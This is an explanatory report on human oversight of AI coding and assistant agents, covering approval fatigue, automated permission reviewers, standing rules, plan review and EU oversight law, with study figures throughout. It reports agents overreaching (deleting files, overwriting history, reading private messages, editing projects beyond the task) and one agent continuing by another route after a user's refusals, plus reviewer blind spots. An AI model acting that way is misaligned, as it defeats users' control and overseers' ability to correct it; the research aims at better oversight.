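People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment with far fewer requests. Participants who approved each action let through 96 of 238 overreaching actions (40.3%). The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, and these participants each saw several bad requests in a short time, whereas Anthropic's testers saw only one in a session of otherwise routine requests.

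Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with its experiment. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. "Serious" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. However, users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

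### Commands and plans

In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic takes the low rejection rate for permission requests as a sign that many users approve them by reflex.

The rejection rates alone can't establish inattention. If 3% of commands were bad, a perfect reviewer would reject 3% of commands, but so would a careless reviewer who picked them at random and let through 97% of the bad ones. Nobody knows how many of the commands or plans in Anthropic's data were bad. Most commands are probably routine steps such as listing a folder, whereas a plan can be harmless and still not be what the user wanted. The tester experiment is better evidence of inattention, because the researchers knew which command was dangerous.

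The difference between plans and commands still affects where a team should place its decision points. A plan usually arrives once, in ordinary language, while the person is thinking about the task and can ask for something different. The storage team would probably notice "delete everything unopened for a year" more easily in a plan than in the 312th of the 600 commands that carry it out. But approving a plan protects the team only if the agent keeps to it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do.

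Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the tool not to ask again about shell commands (text commands to the computer's operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they grew less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when rushed. The paper argues that repeated clicks on "allow" may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work. Developers should therefore not treat these clicks as evidence that the user wants the system to make the same decision alone in future.

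### Why attention declines

The problem predates AI agents. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge identified what she called an irony of automation. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator loses the skills and awareness needed to step in, so the operator is least prepared when stepping in matters most. A colleague who used to tidy the shared drive by hand knew what each folder was for, but may have forgotten after a year of approving an agent's requests. They need that knowledge to judge the few requests that matter.

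Reviewers' attention declines for several reasons. People watching for rare events tend to miss more of them as time passes, which psychologists call vigilance decline. Reviewers can also develop approval fatigue from answering one request after another. A break or a fresh reviewer should help with both.

Automation complacency, unlike fatigue, comes from the system's good record. If an agent makes one harmful request in 10,000, approving without reading is correct 99.99% of the time, and a well-rested person can learn this as easily as a tired one. Complacency gets worse as the agent improves. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, can affect the first request of the day. Complacency or bias may help explain why Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, when they had answered relatively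 few requests.

Someone who only approves requests can also lose situation awareness, or an understanding of what is going on, which Manheim and Homewood call orienting. To judge a request properly, they need to know what the agent is trying to do, what it has already done and what the action will affect. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current interfaces are not designed to support this much memory and context.

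They recommend deliberate pauses at important moments, rotating reviewers before they tire, and regular practice of the underlying skills. Much of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from studies of chatbots, so the evidence that oversight declines is stronger than the evidence that these remedies would prevent it. They also warn of a feedback loop in which developers train agents on approvals given by inattentive people.

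### A limited supply of attention

If every request uses up some attention, a question about a harmless action makes the person more likely to miss a harmful one later. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a simulated reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of *C* requests. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20%:

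*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)),

where ℓ is the number of requests so far. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer has a 60% chance of catching a dangerous action at request 45 and a 20% chance from request 65 onwards.

Turan applied this curve to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, chosen to include many hard cases. A system that combined rules with a language model scored the risk of each action. Actions that scored below a threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to the simulated reviewer. A higher threshold lets more of the dangerous actions run without review but leaves the reviewer more alert for the others.

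| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, reviewing everything is less safe than reviewing about two-thirds of the actions. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. Turan also assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes mistakes, which is especially optimistic given that Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early on. The relative decline is more realistic, since the testers' catch rate fell to less than a third of its early level and the simulated reviewer's falls to a fifth.

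Reviewers may also disagree about which actions are dangerous. When Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in three roles, it labeled 45 of them safe as a cautious reviewer and 87 as a pragmatic one.

Code review provides evidence from real people. Developers usually submit changes as a pull request, which colleagues check before the changes join the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as much work.

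| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers therefore seemed to have a roughly fixed capacity for careful review, and most of the extra work was either approved quickly or left to machines. A pull request combines many actions, so approving each action separately would have overloaded these reviewers much sooner.

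The change did not cause an obvious drop in quality. Developers merged about the same share of pull requests as before, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues warn that these measures can miss defects and code that is hard to maintain. The company was unusually committed to AI and did not limit its developers' use of the tools, so the shift may be smaller elsewhere.

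*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar trend in open-source AI projects, where human review tends to fall as signs of AI automation increase. AI-assisted pull requests typically received less review than others, but this gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a debate between developers who see human review as the bottleneck and those who want people to remain accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM takes an extreme position, instructing agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

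### How experienced users supervise

Some users stop approving each action and watch the agent instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked for this change in millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. It used whole sessions from Claude Code and single tool calls (individual uses of a tool, such as running a command) from other companies' agents.

| Measure | Newer users or simplest tasks | Experienced users or most complex tasks |
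|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | about 20%, below 50 sessions of experience | over 40%, by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5%, at around 10 sessions | about 9% |
| Tool calls with some human involvement | 87% | 67% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but in a different way. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and a law requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

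The data are consistent with experienced users changing how they supervise, but don't show that they are more watchful. Suppose people interrupt only in sessions where they have switched to automatic approval, and interrupt a quarter of the turns in those sessions. If 20% of all turns fall in such sessions, people interrupt 5% of all turns. If 40% do, they interrupt 10%, without anyone watching more closely. The news site The Decoder describes the result less enthusiastically than Anthropic does, saying that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often".

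People can also interrupt an agent for reasons unrelated to safety. When Claude sorted the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common was to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%). In another 17% of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruption rate therefore doesn't measure how many harmful actions people stopped or missed.

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. These stops suggest that the agent can recognise some of its own uncertainty, though Anthropic warns that it may still pause at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

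The findings have other limits. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some experienced users may simply have changed a setting they never liked. They may also have taken on harder tasks that needed more interruptions. Claude made the classifications and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 87% and 67% figures are upper limits. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where people can test the results. Someone who supervises legal or medical work may need as much expertise to check it as to do it, and could find it much harder to know when to intervene.

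### What one action can hide

Even an attentive person can judge an action only by what the approval request shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request gave too little information to judge (some reports involved both). These reports can show how approval fails but not how often, because people are more likely to report dramatic failures than ordinary successes.

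Permission requests usually show a command but not its effect on the files, which determines the harm. In one of the researchers' examples, a user told the agent Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex asked for approval of a multi-part script that also checked whether the file existed and searched it afterwards. Short commands can be just as uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script doesn't show what the script contains.

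The researchers also built 11 small projects in which an ordinary command had a hidden destructive effect. In one, the command to clean up temporary files also deleted the project's documentation. Claude Code recognised the danger beforehand and asked its user in only one of the 11 projects.

They then repeated the tasks on YoloFS, a file system that lists the changes after each command and holds back every change until the user accepts it. Claude Code used this list to find and undo the damage in eight projects. In the other three, it treated the changes as normal, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS also reduced user decisions from an average of 0.9 to 0.4 per task, with about the same success rate.

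A team with such a file system could let the storage agent finish its work and then, before the changes take effect, approve a list of the files that would actually be deleted. This would not help with anything that can't be held for approval, such as an email the agent has already sent.

In other cases, the command and its effect are clear, but whether the action is acceptable depends on earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send only summary totals to an external auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report and later asks to send that report to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's restriction.

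They tested four ways of presenting such requests. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the person saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
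| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is uncertain. After adjustment, results with the consequence display were 7.9 percentage points better than with the log, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. For violations that depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either display. The consequence display is also only as reliable as the software that traces each file's history, which detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test.

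Half the requests in the experiment were harmful, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. With the best display, they still refused 14.2% of the harmless requests. At that rate, someone reviewing every action of a 600-step storage job with one harmful action would refuse about 85 harmless ones. People would soon learn that nearly all the requests were harmless and become less suspicious. They would then refuse fewer harmless requests but probably also approve more harmful ones. Hossain and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend further studies in which harmful requests are rarer.

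### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that covers uses such as recruitment. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the supplier must provide the system in a way that enables the people who oversee it to do five things, as appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems;
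- stay aware that they may rely on it too much (automation bias);
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- intervene or stop the system.

The Act also requires the organisation that uses the system to ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. None of the five abilities requires a person to approve every action. An organisation could have someone approve thousands of actions a day and still fail to provide effective oversight if that person doesn't understand the actions.

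Deciding what would prove that oversight works is harder. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines this problem for Article 14. A training certificate might show that someone knows about automation bias, but not that they can resist it. Planting known errors, much as Anthropic did with its testers, would give more direct evidence.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for placing the duty concerning automation bias mainly on the providers of AI systems. The paper argues that this doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can warn about overreliance, but the reviewer's employer usually decides how many requests the reviewer must answer in an hour.

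These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### Where approving each action still works

Approving individual actions works best when there are few of them, the person has time to think, the request shows what the action will do, and a mistake would be serious. In Anthropic's usage data, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. At that rate, a job with 600 tool calls would include about five irreversible actions, few enough for a person to consider each one carefully.

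The earlier rule for irreversible actions, *q*ε*D* > *c*, shows how much this selection matters. Suppose a mistake would lose 40 hours of work, and a quick look at a request takes 16 seconds, as it did for Hossain's volunteers, and catches 13.6% of harmful actions, as it did for Anthropic's testers. Checking is worthwhile only if the action has more than about a 1 in 1,200 chance of causing the loss. The risk from listing a folder is far below this threshold, while the risk from emptying a recycle bin with a 1% chance of containing an irreplaceable file is far above it.

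For the recycle bin, a quick look would save about 3 minutes of expected loss. A 33-second review that caught 76% of harmful actions, as with the best display in Hossain's experiment, would save about 18 minutes. The catch rates come from different settings and could be lower on a real drive, but a clearer request is probably worth the extra seconds when the possible loss is this large.

Asking less often protects people only if the system still asks about the harmful action. At the testers' rates, a person asked to approve all 600 actions would have about a 6% chance of stopping one disastrous deletion. If the system asked about only ten actions, the chance would be about 17% if the deletion were among them and zero otherwise. Asking about ten is therefore safer if those ten include the harmful action more than about 35% of the time. This seems achievable for a known danger such as emptying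 the bin, but less so for a script that hides its effects.

Developers already let people do more than approve or reject an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Amazon Web Services lets its agents either ask for confirmation or return control to a person, who can change the details of an action or add information before it runs. In the second case, the person acts more like the mentor in Plaut and colleagues' theorems. The document also reports that Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core weakness of such controls.

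Anthropic has an automated reviewer but still recommends that people personally review an agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. Before emptying the shared drive's bin, the storage agent could ask a colleague who knows the projects, and show them which files have no other copy, who last opened each one and how much money deleting them would save. The files could stay in the bin until that colleague has had time to look.

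## Do rules set in advance protect better than case-by-case approval?

A colleague can't think as carefully about every deletion as about emptying the recycle bin, so the team might set standing rules before the agent starts. A standing rule is a permission that covers a whole class of actions, usually set to allow, ask or never. An experiment from August 2026 found that standing rules stopped less overreach than case-by-case approval, even though a rule such as "never empty the recycle bin" needs no attention while the agent works and a tired approver can't weaken it.

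### One simulated day

For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan analysed data from 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, such as sorting email and arranging a trip to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven were overreach, such as attempts to buy a $25 lounge pass, announce the trip publicly and read the person's private messages.

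Yan compared three arrangements:

- **Per-action approval.** 34 people allowed or refused each action.
- **Automated review.** A language model had judged every action before the study. It let eight run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones. 44 people worked this way.
- **Standing rules.** 35 people first chose allow, ask or never for each of four classes: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five required actions belonged to none of these classes and ran automatically.

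| Average per person | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests to answer | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). When Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, only the difference from per-action approval remained statistically significant. All three groups let nearly all the required actions through, so no group blocked more overreach by simply refusing everything.

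Standing rules cut requests by about 40% but did not reliably save time. People spent about 98 seconds answering requests under their rules, which implies that writing the four rules took about 31 seconds. Reusing the rules on a second day would save them about 44 seconds compared with approving each action.

### Rules that mostly said "ask"

The 35 people in the standing-rules group wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Because an "ask" rule leaves the decision for later, most overreaching actions came back to the person who had written the rule.

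| Rule that applied | Overreaching actions | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

A person had therefore approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran, or 90%.

The popularity of "ask" explains why the rules did little good, but not why people with rules did worse than people without any. People with rules approved 66.8% of the overreaching requests they saw, compared with 40.3% in the per-action group, and their approval rate was the highest of the three groups for each of the seven actions. At the per-action group's rate, about 80 of the 199 requests would have run, and the rules would have blocked 61% of all overreach, almost the same as per-action approval.

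Selection may explain part of this difference. People who had chosen "never" for a class received no requests about it, so those who did receive requests may have been more permissive to begin with. Selection can't explain the whole difference, because a gap remains when everyone is counted. In the standing-rules group, ten people had forbidden access to private information, two had allowed it, and 17 of the remaining 23 approved the request to read their messages. The assistant therefore read the messages of 19 of 35 people (54%), compared with 12 of 34 (35%) under per-action approval.

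The reason people with rules approved more is unknown. Perhaps they thought the important limits were already in place and treated the remaining requests as formalities. They felt about as much in control as the other groups, so a team can't rely on its sense of control to tell whether its rules are working.

Their approvals also conflicted with their earlier answers. Before the simulated day, everyone answered eight questions about what an assistant should do automatically, ask about or never do. In 56 cases, someone in the standing-rules group answered "never" to a question about an overreaching action but then wrote an "ask" rule that covered it. They later approved the action in 24 of those cases. Some may have had good reasons to change their minds once they saw the details.

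People had understandable reasons to avoid firm rules. The spending category included both the lounge pass and a $35 airport ride that the task required, so a "never" rule would have blocked the ride too. The "never" rules that people did write blocked 11 required actions along with 31 overreaching ones. Both actions involving private information were overreach, but 23 of the 35 people still chose "ask" for that category. They couldn't know in advance that "never" wouldn't block any required actions there.

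### What the experiment can't isolate

Yan compared whole arrangements, so people with standing rules differed in several ways from people who approved each action. They wrote their own rules, made decisions earlier, and made them about broad classes of actions. The experiment can't show which of these differences mattered. It also didn't assign anyone a set of firm rules, so it tests the rules people write when they are free to postpone the decision. It is much weaker evidence about rules that forbid something.

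Recruitment was also not fully random, because after the initial random assignment Yan added people only to the standing-rules group, which had fallen behind. The result does not depend on these added people. In the initial sample, which had only 16 people with standing rules, the gaps were slightly larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points.

The automated reviewer in the experiment could allow an action or refer it to a person, but could not block it. People therefore made the final decision on all seven overreaching actions in that group too. The result doesn't show how standing rules compare with a reviewer that blocks actions itself, as Anthropic's does.

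The study took about 11 minutes and put no real money or messages at risk. Over several months, people might learn which classes they can safely forbid, or tire of the requests their "ask" rules produce.

### When "ask" is the best rule

"Ask" is only as safe as the answers people give. Suppose the storage agent will propose 50 useful deletions and one harmful one. If the team forbids deletions, someone makes the 50 useful ones by hand, at a minute each. If the agent asks, each of the 51 answers takes 16 seconds, and the person refuses the harmful deletion 60% of the time, roughly as in Yan's per-action group. If the harmful deletion would cause *D* minutes of extra work, the expected work in minutes is *D* for "allow", 13.6 + 0.4*D* for "ask" and 50 for "never".

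| Loss from the harmful deletion | Allow | Ask | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 | 16 | 50 |
| 1 hour | 60 | 38 | 50 |
| 40 hours | 2,400 | 974 | 50 |

The "ask" rule loses the least time only when the loss is between about 23 and 91 minutes. If people approved two-thirds of harmful requests, as the standing-rules group did, this range would shrink to 41–54 minutes. For smaller losses, the team should let the agent proceed, and for larger ones it should forbid the action and do the work itself.

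A narrower rule can do better than any of these. If the team allowed deleting exact duplicates and forbade deleting files with no other copy, it might get most of the useful deletions without the harmful one. Yan suggests that a system could look for patterns in people's answers and propose such rules. For example, after someone approves several messages to the same recipient, it might offer to allow all messages to that recipient. The person would have to confirm the rule, which matters because repeated approvals may reflect fatigue.

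Narrow rules work only if software can recognise which actions they cover. Yan built a separate program that uses a language model to sort an agent's tools into classes from their names, descriptions and expected inputs. Three people labelled 120 tools for comparison. In a simulation of "never" rules, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to a person reduced the share of tools missed to 11% but raised the share stopped or referred unnecessarily to 7%. The program also classified each tool as a whole, so it couldn't distinguish deleting a duplicate from deleting the only copy of a contract. The study itself used fixed classifications, so these errors did not affect its results.

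### Applying earlier words to later actions

Anthropic's automated reviewer judges each action separately and uses the user's own messages to decide what they have authorised. Anthropic described the design in March 2026. Actions pass through up to three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run without review. So do actions that the user's own "always allow" rules cover. The system suspends very broad rules, such as permission to run any shell command, because they would let the most dangerous actions bypass the reviewer.
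2. Changes to files inside the project folder also run without review, since programmers can usually inspect and reverse them.
3. A language model reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The reviewing model treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches" therefore doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an instruction. The model also considers an action's effect as well as its wording, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the model evaluates what the script does.

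The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This stops the agent arguing for its own plan and keeps out hostile instructions hidden in a web page or file. When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the reviewer became worse at recognising overeager actions. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well, the reviewer missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked actions users had plainly requested.

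Review has two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the model examines the action again and reasons in writing before deciding.

| Errors | Fast check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, from 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, from 1,000 artificial ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

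In a job with 600 harmless actions, the fast check alone would block about 51, while the full process would block only two or three. The second stage makes the system usable but lets more harmful actions through.

The 17% figure is uncertain because it represents about nine missed actions in a sample of 52, which is consistent with a true rate between about 9% and 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it omits any harmful actions that nobody noticed. In the later experiment with 1,053 testers, the reviewer missed 11% of dangerous commands, but those commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous.

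### Consent to one thing and to another

In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a pull request, the agent tried to overwrite the project's recorded history, and the reviewer took the request as permission. In other cases, the reviewer treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions to correct this, but found no change that did more good than harm.

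Consent has a scope, and two actions can resemble each other closely while only one falls within it. Suppose the storage team tells its agent to "clear out the finished projects" and approves moving the 2021 folder to the recycle bin. The agent then proposes:

- moving the 2022 folder to the bin, which is the same act on a different target;
- deleting the 2021 folder permanently, which is a different act on the same target;
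- moving every project folder that nobody has opened for a month, which extends the act to far more files.

The team's earlier words and its approval seem to support each proposal. But the team may have approved the first move because it knew the 2021 clients had left, or because it could still restore the folder. An approval doesn't include the reason for it, so a reviewer that sees only the approval has to guess which later actions the same reason would justify.

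One remedy is to interpret consent narrowly and allow only the exact act on the exact target. The reviewer would then have to refuse many actions the team wants or refer them to a person, which brings back the many requests the reviewer was meant to prevent. The balance between misses and false alarms therefore depends partly on how broadly the reviewer interprets what people say. A better model can't eliminate this problem if the team never stated the relevant reason.

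Delegation makes it harder to trace consent. When an agent gives part of its work to a subagent, the agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message. If the storage agent told a subagent to delete the whole archive, a reviewer that saw only the subagent's work would find that the subagent had followed its instruction. Anthropic therefore checks the instruction when the agent delegates the work, while the reviewer can still compare it with what the user said, and checks the subagent's actions when the results come back.

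The scope of a refusal can be unclear. One programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests from the coding agent Codex. The agent stopped asking but continued by another route, and the programmer couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusal. Someone who refuses to let an agent read a password file might mean "don't open this file" or "don't do anything that needs my password". The paper recommends that permission systems let people say which they mean.

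When Anthropic's reviewer blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and instructs it to find a safer approach without working around the block. This helps with false alarms, since the agent can usually finish the job another way. It also relies on the agent to understand what the refusal was meant to prevent, and so which other actions it rules out, just as the agent must judge which actions an approval covers.

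### Is automated review still human intervention?

When the automated reviewer blocks an action, no person makes a choice and the agent carries on, so the block is not a decision point. A person's earlier decision still has an effect through the instruction or settings they wrote. Automated review is therefore closer to goal-setting with limits than to human-in-the-loop control.

How much the user decides depends on what they told the agent. If they told it to leave a certain folder alone, a reviewer that blocks the folder's deletion is applying their decision. If they only said "tidy up", the outcome depends mainly on the reviewing model and on more than twenty default rules that Anthropic wrote for actions such as mass deletion and disabling logs. Users can change these rules, but the system works even if they write none.

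If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, it stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If the agent is running without an interface for asking, the system ends the process. This catches an agent that keeps attempting forbidden actions, but it can't help with a single harmful action that the reviewer mistakenly allows, because no one is told about it.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that models can't replace people in these decisions. They reviewed 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins available by April 2026. They found no product that used a model to infer the user's intent and then checked actions against it, and concluded that the industry had learned to rely on people. That finding is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reviewer, which makes this check on every shell command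 it examines.

Their other arguments are stronger. Instructions are often too vague to judge actions against, and a more capable model can't recover facts about a person's wishes that nobody gave it. An attacker who can manipulate the agent may also be able to manipulate the reviewer, although Anthropic reduces this risk by hiding tool results from the reviewer. In an outside test that Yan cites, automated permission systems missed some excessive actions when the prompts were deliberately ambiguous.

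Wang and colleagues conclude that people's direct statements are more reliable than a model's inferences, but they did not test this on users. Yan's results cast doubt on it for approvals. In 24 cases, people approved something they had earlier said an assistant should never do, so at least one of the two statements was a poor guide to what they wanted. Only people can supply the missing facts about their purposes, but asking them to click "allow" is an unreliable way to collect those facts.

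### Actions, plans, sessions and classes

A person's answer can cover one action or a great deal of work. How much each answer covers determines how many questions the storage team gets and what it can judge when it answers.

| What one answer covers | Questions in the 600-action job | What the team can judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 600 | This step, if the request shows its effect | Too many questions |
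| One plan | One, plus one for each change of plan | The overall approach | The agent may depart from the plan |
| One session | One | Whether to trust the agent with this access | The agent may use the access for other things |
| One class of consequence | None under "allow" or "never", one per action under "ask" | Whether this kind of action is acceptable | A class may mix wanted and unwanted actions |

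In most of the products with approval requests that Wang and colleagues examined, users approve or reject single commands or tool calls. They point out that these requests usually show only the command, while more informative displays, such as a plan summary or a list of changes, accompany rarer kinds of approval. This may be one reason people reject plans far more often than commands (39% compared with 3% in Anthropic's data). With the coding agent Devin, users review the plan before work starts and the finished changes before they are added to the main program. The second check lets people catch any departure from the plan, provided the agent's work can still be undone.

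There is a long gap between approving a plan and seeing its result. *Let the Agent Do It?* mentions an earlier study in which 48 people preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, because one early mistake can spoil everything that follows. The storage team could approve the plan and then check the agent's work after the first folder, when a misunderstanding would have affected only a few files.

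Session-level approval requires the least effort from people but also gives them the least to evaluate. One programmer in *Let the Agent Do It?* gave an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change one project, and it changed others as well. The agent exceeded its task while staying within its permissions, because folder permissions define where an agent may act but not what it should do there.

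Many products also let people turn a single approval into a lasting one by choosing "always allow". Wang and colleagues call the result scope creep, because each choice adds permissions that nothing later removes. They found only two products that let people narrow the agent's permissions during use, and almost none that showed how far those permissions had expanded. If the storage team clicked "always allow" for one deletion each week, after a year the agent might have 52 permissions that nobody could list. A standing rule is easier to review, because someone wrote it deliberately and can reread it.

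The form of a rule also affects whether the agent has to obey it. Many products let users write rules in ordinary language in a file the agent reads. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent enforces these rules on itself, so they fail if it misunderstands or ignores them. Rules enforced by separate software are more dependable, but a developer or administrator usually has to write them. People without technical training therefore tend to get the weakest enforcement, unless someone builds a simpler way to write enforceable rules.

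Practitioners combine these methods. *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About half of those 107 said they set limits in advance, and about half said they checked the result at the end. Only 31% said they reviewed changes step by step. When an approval request arrived, 48% said they read it carefully, 34% skimmed it and 21% approved by default.

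Their answers give some support to rules based on consequences. Of those surveyed, 98% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 82% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. But 62% said they would never grant access to sensitive data, and 56% said the same of full administrator rights. Rules could allow the first two and forbid the last two. Deletion was harder to classify, since 69% were less willing to permit it but only 23% ruled it out, and interviewees cared a lot about whether they could restore the files. However, these people were only saying what they would do. In Yan's experiment, 17 of the 35 people with standing rules approved at least one overreaching action of a kind they had earlier said an assistant should never take.

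After examining 22 agent systems, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) suggest in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* that regulators could require products to let users write such rules. They warn that rules may be ambiguous and that agents might nudge people towards approval. Yan's experiment adds another difficulty, since a product could fully meet the requirement while most of its users chose "ask" for everything.

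### Grading intervention by risk and reversibility

More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to a report on AI safety priorities that followed a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They assume that people can't approve every step of a long task, so they recommend placing human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is. People would approve some actions beforehand, review others in batches, and monitor the rest with help from AI. Operators could relax these requirements as an agent proved reliable.

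The contributors cite a framework from Singapore's government that lists four occasions for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits the user has set. Under this framework, the storage agent might move duplicates to the recycle bin without asking, report once a day which files it has compressed, and wait for a person's approval before emptying the bin. For reversible actions, Yan also proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel before the action runs.

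The case for treating irreversible actions differently is strong because later review can't undo them. There is much less evidence that the whole scheme works. The contributors mainly cite government frameworks and developers' descriptions of their own products, which show that many organisations have adopted similar designs, but not that the designs prevent more harm. They call for research on how people use agents after release and on which practices work in real use.

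Experiments offer only indirect support. RTBAS, a research system that asks for confirmation only when an action seems risky, stopped every targeted attack in controlled tests and made the agent only 2% less useful. But Wang and colleagues found no product that used it, and the tests covered outside attackers, not agents that are overeager to help their users.

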